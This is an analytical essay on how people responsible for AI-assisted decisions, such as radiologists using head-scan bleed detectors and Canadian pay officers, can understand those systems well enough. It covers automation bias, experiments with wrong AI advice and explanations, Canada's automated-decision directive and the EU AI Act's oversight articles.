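# Making sure the people responsible for AI decisions understand them well enough

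## What it means to understand an AI decision, and why explanations are not enough

AI systems now make or recommend many decisions that people once made unaided, such as which scan a doctor reads first, whether a bank lends and when a car brakes. Someone is still responsible for each decision, whether they sign off the individual case, run the system or approve its use. Lawmakers rely on these people as a safeguard, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. The safeguard fails if they cannot tell when the system has gone wrong. Developers have often tried to help them with model explanations, which describe why a model gave a certain output. Experiments suggest that an explanation alone does little to help a person faced with a wrong output, and much of what responsible people need to know is not about any single output.

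### One head scan and the people who answer for it

A hospital takes a CT scan of the head of a patient who has fallen. Software searches the images for bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage). When it finds a suspect area, it flags the scan in the radiologist's worklist and outlines the area on an image. The radiologist reads the scan, accepts or rejects the flag, and signs the report. If the software and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the patient may reach a neurosurgeon too late.

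*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through this case and gives duties to many more people. A senior radiologist audits colleagues' decisions. Over months, a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy when scanners, patients or software change. A governance committee, or the manager who approved the software, can restrict its use to certain patients or suspend it. The provider, the company that developed the software, can retrain the model.

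The radiologist is a reviewer, someone who checks individual outputs and can change them, and above all needs to know whether a bright patch on a scan is blood. Some of the knowledge that helps answer this can't be found on any single scan. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, had 30 radiologists recheck 1,315 head scans from 44 British hospitals (some of the authors work for the software's maker). The auditors found bleeding on 112 scans. The software had missed 16 of these, mostly small bleeds in the space around the brain. Of the 165 flags it raised, 69 were false, including 21 caused by patients moving in the scanner, 15 by tumours and 14 by calcified structures. A radiologist who has this list of causes will check a flag on a blurred scan more carefully, but compiling the list is the kind of work the safety officer does.

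The approving manager needs to know how such figures carry over to their own hospital. In the audit, the software found 86 percent of the bleeds and correctly left 94 percent of the scans without one unflagged, yet only 58 percent of its flags were right. Only 8.5 percent of scans showed a bleed, so there were far more scans that could produce a false alarm than a correct flag. In a stroke unit where 30 percent of scans show bleeding, the same two rates would make about 86 percent of flags right. But the rates may also change. In an earlier Swedish study of patients from a stroke registry, the same software detected about 97 percent of bleeds.

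Error rates also differ between products. Three tools in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) missed 15 of 580, 11 of 238 and 19 of 283 bleeds over more than 15 months of routine use. The first tool missed the smallest share but raised false alarms on about a quarter of the scans without bleeding, compared with less than 9 percent for each of the other two. The comparison is rough because each tool read a different mix of scans, but a manager's choice of tool also affects the number of false alarms.

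The developer has to know the whole process. The software in the British audit computes a probability of bleeding between 0 and 1 and raises a flag when the probability exceeds a set threshold. Radiologists saw the flag and the outline, but no information about the type of bleed. The developer has to decide where to put the threshold and which scans to train on, and has to tell users what they can act on. In this case, the developer warned that metal implants, earlier surgery and movement in the scanner lead to wrong outputs.

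### Adequate understanding

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and employers cannot test for it if it is defined by a person's mental representations. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities: recognising what a piece of information stands for, assessing it, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Which abilities matter depends on the person. In their example of a hiring system, a rejected applicant wants to know why the application failed, the hiring manager may need to know how the system uses applicants' data, and the developer needs to know how the code does this. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts the approach and counts people as understanding something if they have at least one of the relevant abilities. That standard is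 too low for somebody answerable for a diagnosis, because they could meet it just by reading a probability score correctly.

A responsible person understands an AI system adequately when they know enough to tell when it is likely to be wrong, notice when it is wrong, and act correctly, at a rate suited to the stakes. The radiologist expects errors on a blurred scan, sees that the outline surrounds a calcified structure, removes the finding from the report, and tells the safety officer if it keeps happening. The definition includes a rate because nobody catches every error and an organisation can measure a rate.

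*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) makes a related distinction between comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. A person can have one without the other. For example, a radiologist may be able to describe how a neural network learns without knowing which scans mislead the network they use.

People's sense that they understand something is a poor guide to whether they do. Speith and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that they had systematically overrated their understanding. AI output can make this worse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which longer explanations made users more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong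 ones. If a hospital asks its radiologists whether they understand the software, their answers will mostly reflect how confident they are.

### Why understanding needs company

A radiologist can see exactly what is wrong with a flag and still let a bad report through. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

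- **Causal power:** they can make a real difference to the system or to its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on any of the actions open to them and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other people affected.

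Understanding belongs to the second condition, and it achieves nothing if any of the others is missing. Without causal power, a person can see the harm but cannot prevent it. Sterz and colleagues give the examples of a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Self-control can fail in a well-informed person who has not slept, or whose job is too dull to hold their attention, such as watching a fleet of driverless cars. Intentions can fail too. Reviewers may accept outputs they know to be wrong if they must file a report after every override, meaning every decision to reject or change an output, or if their productivity targets reward fast acceptance.

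Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If so, an organisation that denies its reviewers power or knowledge cannot fairly blame them. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations deny them these anyway, and that the overseers become scapegoats. The four conditions come from conceptual argument, and no experiment is needed to show that an overseer cannot stop a system if the stop button does not work. But the argument does not settle how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because the answer depends on the application.

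### What oversight is supposed to achieve

In a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. Handover means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alone when the images never reach the AI server. Error detection means finding wrong outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

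Synergy requires the reviewer to reject wrong outputs and keep right ones. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports on examiners assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16 percent of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. A campaign to make reviewers more suspicious would probably produce more of these false overrides.

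Meta-analyses find that people working with AI often do no better than the better of the two alone, but head scans are one of the more hopeful cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), the multicentre study of the three tools, found that radiologists with AI were more accurate overall, and missed fewer clinically significant bleeds, than radiologists or AI alone. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025) found a similar result for junior radiologists on 682 injured patients. AI errors can still slow reading. In one study covered by *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a false flag added 1 minute 14 seconds to the median reading time, and a missed bleed added 1 minute 5 seconds.

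One person at a screen cannot do all this, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines weeks or months of data, including alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports. This can reveal a fault that affects one group of patients but may not be noticeable in any individual case. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, and its staff can order retraining or withdraw a product. People in different layers have to share information, because a radiologist who corrects the same false flag every night without telling anyone protects only the patients whose scans they read.

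The researchers tried out the framework by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and diagnosis. In the hiring case, this usefully revealed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. The researchers have not tested whether organisations that use the template have fewer accidents.

### Automation bias

A reviewer with knowledge, authority and good intentions can still fail because of automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking it enough, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, as when the software outlines a calcified structure and the radiologist reports a bleed. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when the software misses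 a small bleed and the radiologist skims the scan and signs it off as clear.

Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, so laziness is a poor explanation for this. In the British audit, 1,134 of the 1,150 unflagged scans had no bleed, so a radiologist would go through about 72 unflagged scans for each one that had a bleed. If nothing bad happens for a while, the result may be what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness".

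The bias can have a large effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The AI was simulated, so these figures are not a basis for predicting error rates in a clinic, but they show that expertise reduces the bias without removing it.

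### Two experiments with wrong advice

Model explanations should help reviewers spot bad reasons behind an output. Two experiments tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw 17 scenarios, five without a recommendation and twelve with one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. A recommendation came with either no explanation, an empty one (a statement that recommendations rested on diagnostic codes), four items from the patient's history that had supposedly driven it, or experts' rules of thumb for prescribing. Five specialists had rated every drug for every patient, and the researchers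 used those ratings to score each clinician's choices, giving 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

| What the clinicians saw | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation (the unaided baseline) | 0.357 |
| Right recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation, all cases | 0.299 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, empty explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong, items from the patient's history | 0.262 |
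| Wrong, experts' rules of thumb | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered scores, and the lowest score, significantly below the unaided baseline, came when the advice included a simple, readable explanation from the patient's history. The explanation therefore did not protect clinicians from wrong advice. The experiment does not show that it made the advice more harmful, because the gap between 0.262 and 0.298 is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. Clinicians did not notice the difference in their performance either, since their confidence stayed around 3.6 or 3.7 out of 5 whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

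Correct advice barely helped the clinicians. They scored 0.356 with the system's help, but would have scored 0.667 if they had blindly followed every recommendation. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent among those with no familiarity, and greater familiarity was associated with lower scores and higher confidence. These results come from an online exercise with a $20 gift card, and clinicians may take more care with real patients.

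Unlike the antidepressant study, the second experiment included explanations that gave an obvious sign when the advice was bad. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the work, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also got heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

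One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted the bones, whose density indicates a person's age, but not the lungs. The fault was therefore visible to anyone who looked at a heatmap and asked what it meant.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The ordinary model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. That difference, 2.3 points after rounding, has a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have had no effect. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

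Jabbour commented that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Gaube and colleagues break the same problem into three steps: the information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. A heatmap makes the information available, but a busy clinician still has to notice and interpret it, just when a confident-looking prediction makes those steps seem unnecessary.

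### What later work has changed

Later research has qualified the verdict on explanations but not overturned it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found thirteen studies that separated right advice from wrong. Wrong advice often lowered diagnostic performance, though experts were less likely to follow it. In some studies, wrong advice also lowered users' trust in the system or their confidence in their own decisions, which is more encouraging than the flat confidence that Jacobs and colleagues saw.

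The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further, arguing that explanations can impair people's ability to detect errors and that methods for verifying outputs are safer. The two clinician experiments do not support a conclusion that strong. One could not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the bad advice, and in the other, results were slightly better with explanations, if anything.

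*Beyond the Steeper Curve* distinguishes fluent explanations, which can create an illusion of understanding, from explanations that make it easy to see where the model's reasoning differs from the person's own, which can improve people's judgement of when to rely on the model. The Michigan heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs, where clinicians know pneumonia occurs, but did not make this mismatch easy to notice.

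Replacing explanations with other kinds of help has drawbacks too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had right but made no significant difference on those it had wrong, which the paper interprets as overreliance. When people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, this pattern disappeared, but on the questions the AI had right, they scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw the top two answers.

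## Deciding how much understanding an application needs

Every way of helping reviewers takes time or money, or reduces accuracy, so an organisation has to decide how much understanding an application needs before it chooses among them. To do this, it can list the decisions, grade the harm a wrong one could do, and then write down who must know what.

The list should contain decisions rather than systems, because one system can make several. The head-scan software flags some scans and leaves others unflagged. A false flag takes up about a minute of a radiologist's time, whereas a missed bleed may kill the patient, so flagging a scan and leaving it unflagged need separate entries.

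Staff should then grade the harm on the assumption that nobody catches the error. If they count safeguards at this stage, a system with a reviewer gets a lower grade than one without, and that lower grade becomes a reason to do without the reviewer.

A Canadian case shows how much the entries in the last step can differ. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), a federal department, built an AI assistant to help its compensation agents clear a backlog of pay cases. According to PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for the project, agents need a solid grasp of compensation policies, the relevant laws and standard procedures to evaluate the assistant's summaries. Their manager needs to know which kinds of case the assistant gets wrong and how often agents overrule it. The official who approves the assistant needs to know what it has been tested on. At the time of the assessment,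 it had run only on synthetic data, for one type of case (employees temporarily filling a higher post) and for cases more than 365 days old. An official who did not know that might approve it for work nobody had tested it on.

### What raises or lowers the requirement

Reviewers understand a system well enough only if they catch a large enough share of its errors, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of that share. Suppose a system handles N cases a year and gets a share e of them wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of those errors. Then N × e × (1 − c) errors get through each year. If the organisation can accept at most T of these, reviewers must catch a share of at least 1 − T/(N × e). For example, if a hypothetical benefits agency's system handles 10,000 cases a year and gets 4 percent wrong, it makes 400 errors. If the agency can accept at most 40, reviewers must catch at least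 90 percent of them.

**Severity** lowers T. Where an uncaught error can kill someone, T is close to zero and the required catch rate is close to 100 percent. Few reviewers come close to that, and even the very experienced readers in the mammogram experiment fell far short. Severity also increases the number of people who need to understand the system, because an organisation that cannot rely on its reviewers alone needs managers who know the system well enough to restrict it.

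**Volume** can raise the share of errors that reviewers must catch while reducing the time they have for each case. If the agency grows to 100,000 cases and still accepts only 40 uncaught errors, its reviewers must catch 99 percent of the errors. Five reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year would have less than five minutes for each case, down from 48 at the lower volume. The agency might say that ten times as many cases justify ten times as many uncaught errors, which would keep the required rate at 90 percent. Each applicant would then face the same risk as before, but 400 people would be left with a wrong decision instead of 40. High volume also means that a single fault can recur thousands of times, so somebody has to look for patterns across cases as well as review individual ones.

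**Reversibility** affects when the people responsible need to understand a decision. If staff can undo it, an audit or a complaint may reveal an error in time. If they can't, someone has to catch the error before anyone acts on the decision. PSPC rated the impacts of its pay decisions "likely reversible" because agents can amend an incorrect transaction. But this only helps if somebody notices the error, and a person who was refused a benefit without learning why has little reason to appeal. How long an error lasts also matters, even if it can be reversed. An employer can repay missing wages after a year, but the employee may have lost a flat in the meantime.

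**The time available** determines who can use the understanding. A reviewer with an hour can go back to the original documents. A reviewer with three seconds can only recognise a few warning signs and respond as practised, so they need to know fewer things but know them much better. In that case, the people who decide in advance where the system may operate need most of the understanding.

**Independent checking** can lower the level of understanding required more than anything else. PSPC gives the example of a question about when union dues begin for an employee who started mid-month. An agent can check the assistant's answer against the Union Dues Directive without knowing how the assistant found it. A reviewer has no comparable source for checking a prediction that a claimant will commit fraud, so they need to know how often such predictions have been wrong, and for whom. A check also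 has to be easy enough for people to carry out, and it must not use the same faulty records that caused the system's error.

These factors do not simply add together. A serious decision that a reviewer can check in ten minutes may require less knowledge of the model than a minor one that nobody can check. This is a problem for any scheme that turns the factors into points.

### Canada's scored scheme

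The Canadian federal government has the fullest such scheme, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It launched the directive in 2019 and last amended it on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed governance framework for Canadian organisations, notes that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply. The directive covers systems that support a decision as well as those that make one (Government of Canada, *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*), so it still applies when an officer signs off on the decision. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transport agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the bodies that have used the directive's assessment process.

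The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire a department starts with and how it is scored. The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation through consultations, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The risk score, as a percentage of its maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies. Departments answer the questions at the start of design and again before launch, publish the result, and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

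The questions in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), a draft of the tool's current version, cover much of what matters for understanding. Departments say whether the stakes are very high, whether the impacts are reversible and how long they could last. They also say whether the algorithm is hard to explain, and whether it performs an assessment that no human currently does, which affects whether anyone can check it. They give the proportion of clients affected but not the number, so the answer is the same for a system used on all 200 clients of a small programme as for one used on all two million clients of a large one. No risk question covers how long an officer will have for each case.

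The level then determines the duties. In the table below, the peer review requirements come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which follows the amended directive. The other duties come from the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft of the amendments, so the adopted wording may differ.

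| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| **Typical impact** | Little or none, brief, easily reversible | Moderate, short-term, likely reversible | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| **Peer review** | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, with independent reports |
| **Human decision** | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override | As Level I | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
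| **Training** | How to use the system and explain it at a high level | As Level I | Technical aspects too, with recurring training | As Level III |
| **Approval** | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The assistant deputy minister is the senior official who runs the programme, the deputy head leads the whole department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. So as the possible harm grows, responsibility moves to people further from the system, who depend more on what others tell them about it.

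Peer review is meant to help with that. The reviewers, who normally need five years of relevant experience, first check the department's answers and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they pause the review until the department has dealt with them. They also see the training and instructions for employees, so a department can have an outsider judge whether its staff could oversee the system. However, the guide covers employee training only briefly, under change management.

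The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required only documentation on the system's design and functionality for staff at Level II. At Level III, staff had to complete training courses, and at Level IV, departments also needed a way to verify that staff had completed them. The draft extends role-based training to every level, which is better, but drops the verification requirement. Neither text requires a department to test whether its officers can recognise a wrong output, so an officer could attend every course and still approve whatever the system recommends.

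### How 15 percent can remove the human decision

Suppose a system scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53 percent, which puts it at Level III. If the department's mitigation answers earn at least 80 percent of the 77 available points (62 or more), the scheme deducts 15 percent of the risk score. The score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system moves to Level II.

The deduction lowered the score of PSPC's pay assistant from 54 to 46. The assistant was assessed under the earlier edition of the scoring rules, which set maxima of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. Its mitigation score of 37 passed the 80 percent threshold of 36.8 by 0.2 points. The assistant would have been at Level II even without the deduction. However, the deduction can move a system with a raw score between about 51 and 59 percent from Level III to Level II, and one with a raw score between about 76 and 88 percent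 from Level IV to Level III.

In the worked example, the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. Its staff don't need recurring training or training on the technical aspects. An assistant deputy minister can approve the system instead of the deputy head. The department also no longer has to direct people from the notice about automation to a published explanation, and it probably no longer has to have contingency plans, which the peer review guide lists only for Levels III and IV. One outside expert must still review the system, and anyone refused a benefit must still get an individual explanation.

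The deduction rewards departments for doing more than the minimum, and some of the measures it rewards reduce harm. An audit trail and a log of overrides help staff find errors, and a good appeals process helps staff correct them. A lower level of approval may be reasonable for a department that has done all this.

Removing the human decision is much harder to defend. A department can miss any 15 mitigation points and still qualify. Consultations and privacy measures count towards the threshold, though they do not help anyone recognise a wrong decision. The requirement that a person decide every case also disappears when the mitigation score rises from 61 to 62, yet a wrong refusal does the same damage to the person refused. A cautious department would use the raw score to set human involvement and training, and let the deduction affect only who approves the system. The directive allows this,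 because Level II permits decisions without direct human involvement but does not require them.

Adding the points together causes a larger problem, because simple data can offset grave consequences. A system with the maximum score for impact, type of decision and project, but no points for data, system or algorithm, would have 82 points, or 49 percent. That would put it at Level II, however irreversible the harm. The example is extreme, because no real system would score zero in all three areas. Technical features can also add more points than effects on people do. PSPC's assistant got 4 points for exchanging data with other IT systems and only 2 for a moderate impact on people's health and well-being. An organisation that borrows the scheme should add a rule that one severe and irreversible harm is enough to require a human decision, whatever the total.

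The instructions for unknown answers also make the assessment less cautious about risk. A department that does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a department that does not know how its supplier's algorithm works may get a lower impact level, and less training for the staff who have to oversee it. Peer reviewers can correct such answers, but Level I systems have no peer review.

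Outsiders have few ways to pressure a department that gets this wrong. *Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026) explains that directives of this kind are internal administrative rules that give third parties no rights. The penalty for ignoring them is administrative, though courts can examine a directive indirectly when somebody challenges a particular decision. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the public federal register of AI systems and found that it obscures the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty needed to run them. The study examined what the register discloses, not how offices work, so staff may be better prepared than the register suggests, but the public cannot tell from it.

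### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by category rather than by score. A system qualifies if it has a listed use, such as certain uses in hiring, credit and public benefits, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. For these systems, Article 14 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must build these measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

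Article 14 specifies what overseers must be able to do, which is close to the definition of adequate understanding used here. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but this awareness is a weak protection because a person can know about the bias and still be subject to it.

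Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. This fits the argument of Sterz and colleagues that knowledge is useless without power. Deployers depend on providers for much of the training's content, which is why Article 13 requires instructions for use.

Article 14 requires two people to verify certain biometric matches, but neither article grades systems by risk or sets a share of errors that overseers must catch. EDPS (2026), a checklist on human intervention from the European Data Protection Supervisor, goes slightly further by calling for "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe" oversight where the risk to people is high, and lighter approaches for lower-risk processing. Each organisation must still decide what robust oversight means for its own system. The Canadian directive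 specifies exactly which duties apply at Level III, but those duties concern courses and signatures, whereas the European articles concern what people are able to do. An organisation could sensibly grade its decisions as the Canadian directive does and define the required abilities as Article 14 does, but it would still have to decide what share of errors overseers must catch.

Article 4 also covers AI systems that are not high-risk. Its original version, which began to apply in February 2025, obliged all providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who deal with AI systems. The 2026 amendment began as a Commission proposal to replace this duty with one requiring the Commission and the member states to promote AI literacy. A summary published by the French Sénat calls the company duties vague and notes that some training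 obligations would remain. The criticism is partly fair, because a company could meet a general literacy duty with an hour-long course on how language models work, which would not teach a loan officer which applicants the bank's own model misjudges. For people who oversee high-risk systems, the duty in Article 26 is more useful because it ties competence to a particular system and job.

The 2026 amendments also delayed the high-risk rules. Those for listed uses such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Many European deployers will therefore choose systems and write job descriptions before Articles 14 and 26 bind them, though data protection law already restricts some fully automated decisions. A deployer signing a long contract now would be wise to secure the information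 its reviewers will need later, because it may have little leverage over the provider once the system is in place.

### When no measure is enough

The procedure can produce a requirement that nobody can meet. The imaginary agency with 100,000 cases needed reviewers who catch 99 percent of errors while spending less than five minutes on each case. If tests show that they catch only 60 percent, 1,600 wrong decisions a year get through instead of 40, and better training or a clearer screen is unlikely to close a gap that large.

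The agency can narrow its use of the system. It might let the system approve claims but send every other claim to an officer who decides without seeing the system's output. Any errors that reviewers miss would then be payments to ineligible people, which cost money but do not leave an eligible claimant without support. The agency could also exclude the types of case in which the system does worst, if staff can identify them beforehand. These limits reduce both the number of errors and the harm each one does, so the people who review the system's remaining decisions may be able to understand it as well as the narrower use requires.

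Another option is to check outcomes instead of expecting a reviewer to understand each case. Auditors take a random sample of decisions, work out the right answers independently, and suspend the system if the error rate exceeds a limit. If they check 300 cases and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. This gives the responsible manager good reason to trust the system without understanding how it works. But the method suits only decisions that staff can reverse and that somebody can later establish were right or wrong. Even at an error rate of 1 percent, the agency would make up to 1,000 wrong decisions a year, so it also needs an appeals process that reaches the people affected.

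Where the harm is severe and irreversible and no one can check the output in time, neither approach works, and the organisation should not deploy the system. However, it should also consider how officers perform without the system. If officers working alone make more and worse errors than the system with its imperfect reviewers, refusing to deploy it also harms people. An organisation that uses this argument should have measured both error rates rather than assuming that its officers do worse.

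The Canadian scheme does not steer departments towards this last option. A high score leads to more reviewers, more training and approval by someone more senior, but no score automatically rules out a system. The Treasury Board can refuse a Level IV system, but its members need evidence that the proposed oversight would fail, and none of the duties in the table produces that evidence.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues generally against relying on such oversight. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm's output, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.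 Green reviews evidence that people mostly can't, because they follow wrong advice, override good advice, and do not reliably improve when given explanations or training.

Green draws a second, more troubling conclusion from this. If the overseer cannot catch the errors, requiring one does harm because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer objections to a biased risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The oversight rule then helps bring into use a system that might otherwise have met more resistance. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that official, who had little chance of noticing the error.

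Green therefore proposes relying on institutional oversight instead of individual overseers. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. It would also have to present evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and without that evidence it could not count the oversight as a safeguard. The public and its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with their approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency and ensures that the main decision is made before anyone depends on the system.

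One reply is that Green judges oversight too narrowly. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that lawmakers put people into automated processes for several reasons besides correcting errors. A person may be there to give reasons, treat the applicant with dignity, slow the process down or take responsibility. An official who catches no more errors than chance might still do some of these things well. The point is sound, but it does not justify a policy that promises safety. Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to specify the person's role and provide what the person needs to perform it. If that role is to correct errors, Green's demand for evidence still applies.

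Johann Laux accepts much of the evidence but still wants to keep a human overseer. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux argues that democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions, using devices such as limited terms, collective decisions and duties to give reasons, and that AI oversight can borrow these devices. Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful still, since their four conditions are meant to help organisations design oversight that works. The results Green reviews come from particular tasks, interfaces and incentives, and a better arrangement might do better. These replies therefore weaken the claim that human oversight must fail, but they do not show that any given arrangement works.

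Institutional oversight also depends on people who understand the system. A legislator who reads an agency's justification has less time and less technical knowledge than the official at the screen, and may be as easily reassured by a confidently written document as a clinician is by a confident prediction. The advantage of Green's proposal is that a legislative committee only has to check whether a trial found that officers catch 60 percent of errors or 99 percent, and decide whether the remaining errors are tolerable, rather than judge whether one claimant's score is wrong. A layperson can do this if the agency has run the trial.

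## What developers should build in and write down

A hospital or agency that has bought an AI system can rarely redesign it. The provider therefore determines much of what the people responsible for the system's decisions can understand, by choosing the task and model, deciding what the system displays and logs, and writing the instructions.

### A task narrow enough to describe

The head-scan software looks for one thing in one kind of image, so auditors could trace most of its false flags to a few causes. The list would have to be much longer for a symptom checker that accepts any complaint in the patient's own words, such as the one made by Babylon Health that Britain's National Health Service offered. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the health regulator reported in 2018 that the tool had missed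 serious conditions such as heart attacks.

When a task has to be large, the provider can split it into stages. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), who worked with an Italian bank, describe five stages: extracting facts from CVs and job descriptions, turning the text into lists of numbers, scoring the match, drawing up a shortlist, and a final decision by a recruiter. Extraction is difficult because CV layouts vary widely. If the software misses one of an applicant's jobs, the score will be low, and a recruiter who sees only the score will think the applicant is weak. Showing the recruiter the extracted facts as well lets them compare those facts with the CV.

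The provider should also build the system's limits into the software. According to the TechDispatch, it is not enough for operators to know a system's limitations, and safeguards should stop the system from working beyond its intended function. The Canadian pay assistant had run only on cases of one type that were more than 365 days old. Blocking all other cases in the software protects people better than stating the limit in a manual.

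Narrow limits send every excluded case back to a person, and staff under pressure may mislabel cases to get them through. They also restrict general-purpose models, which are popular partly because one model can extract, score and summarise. But a provider can start with narrow limits and widen them as test results come in, which is easier than taking a feature away from customers who depend on it.

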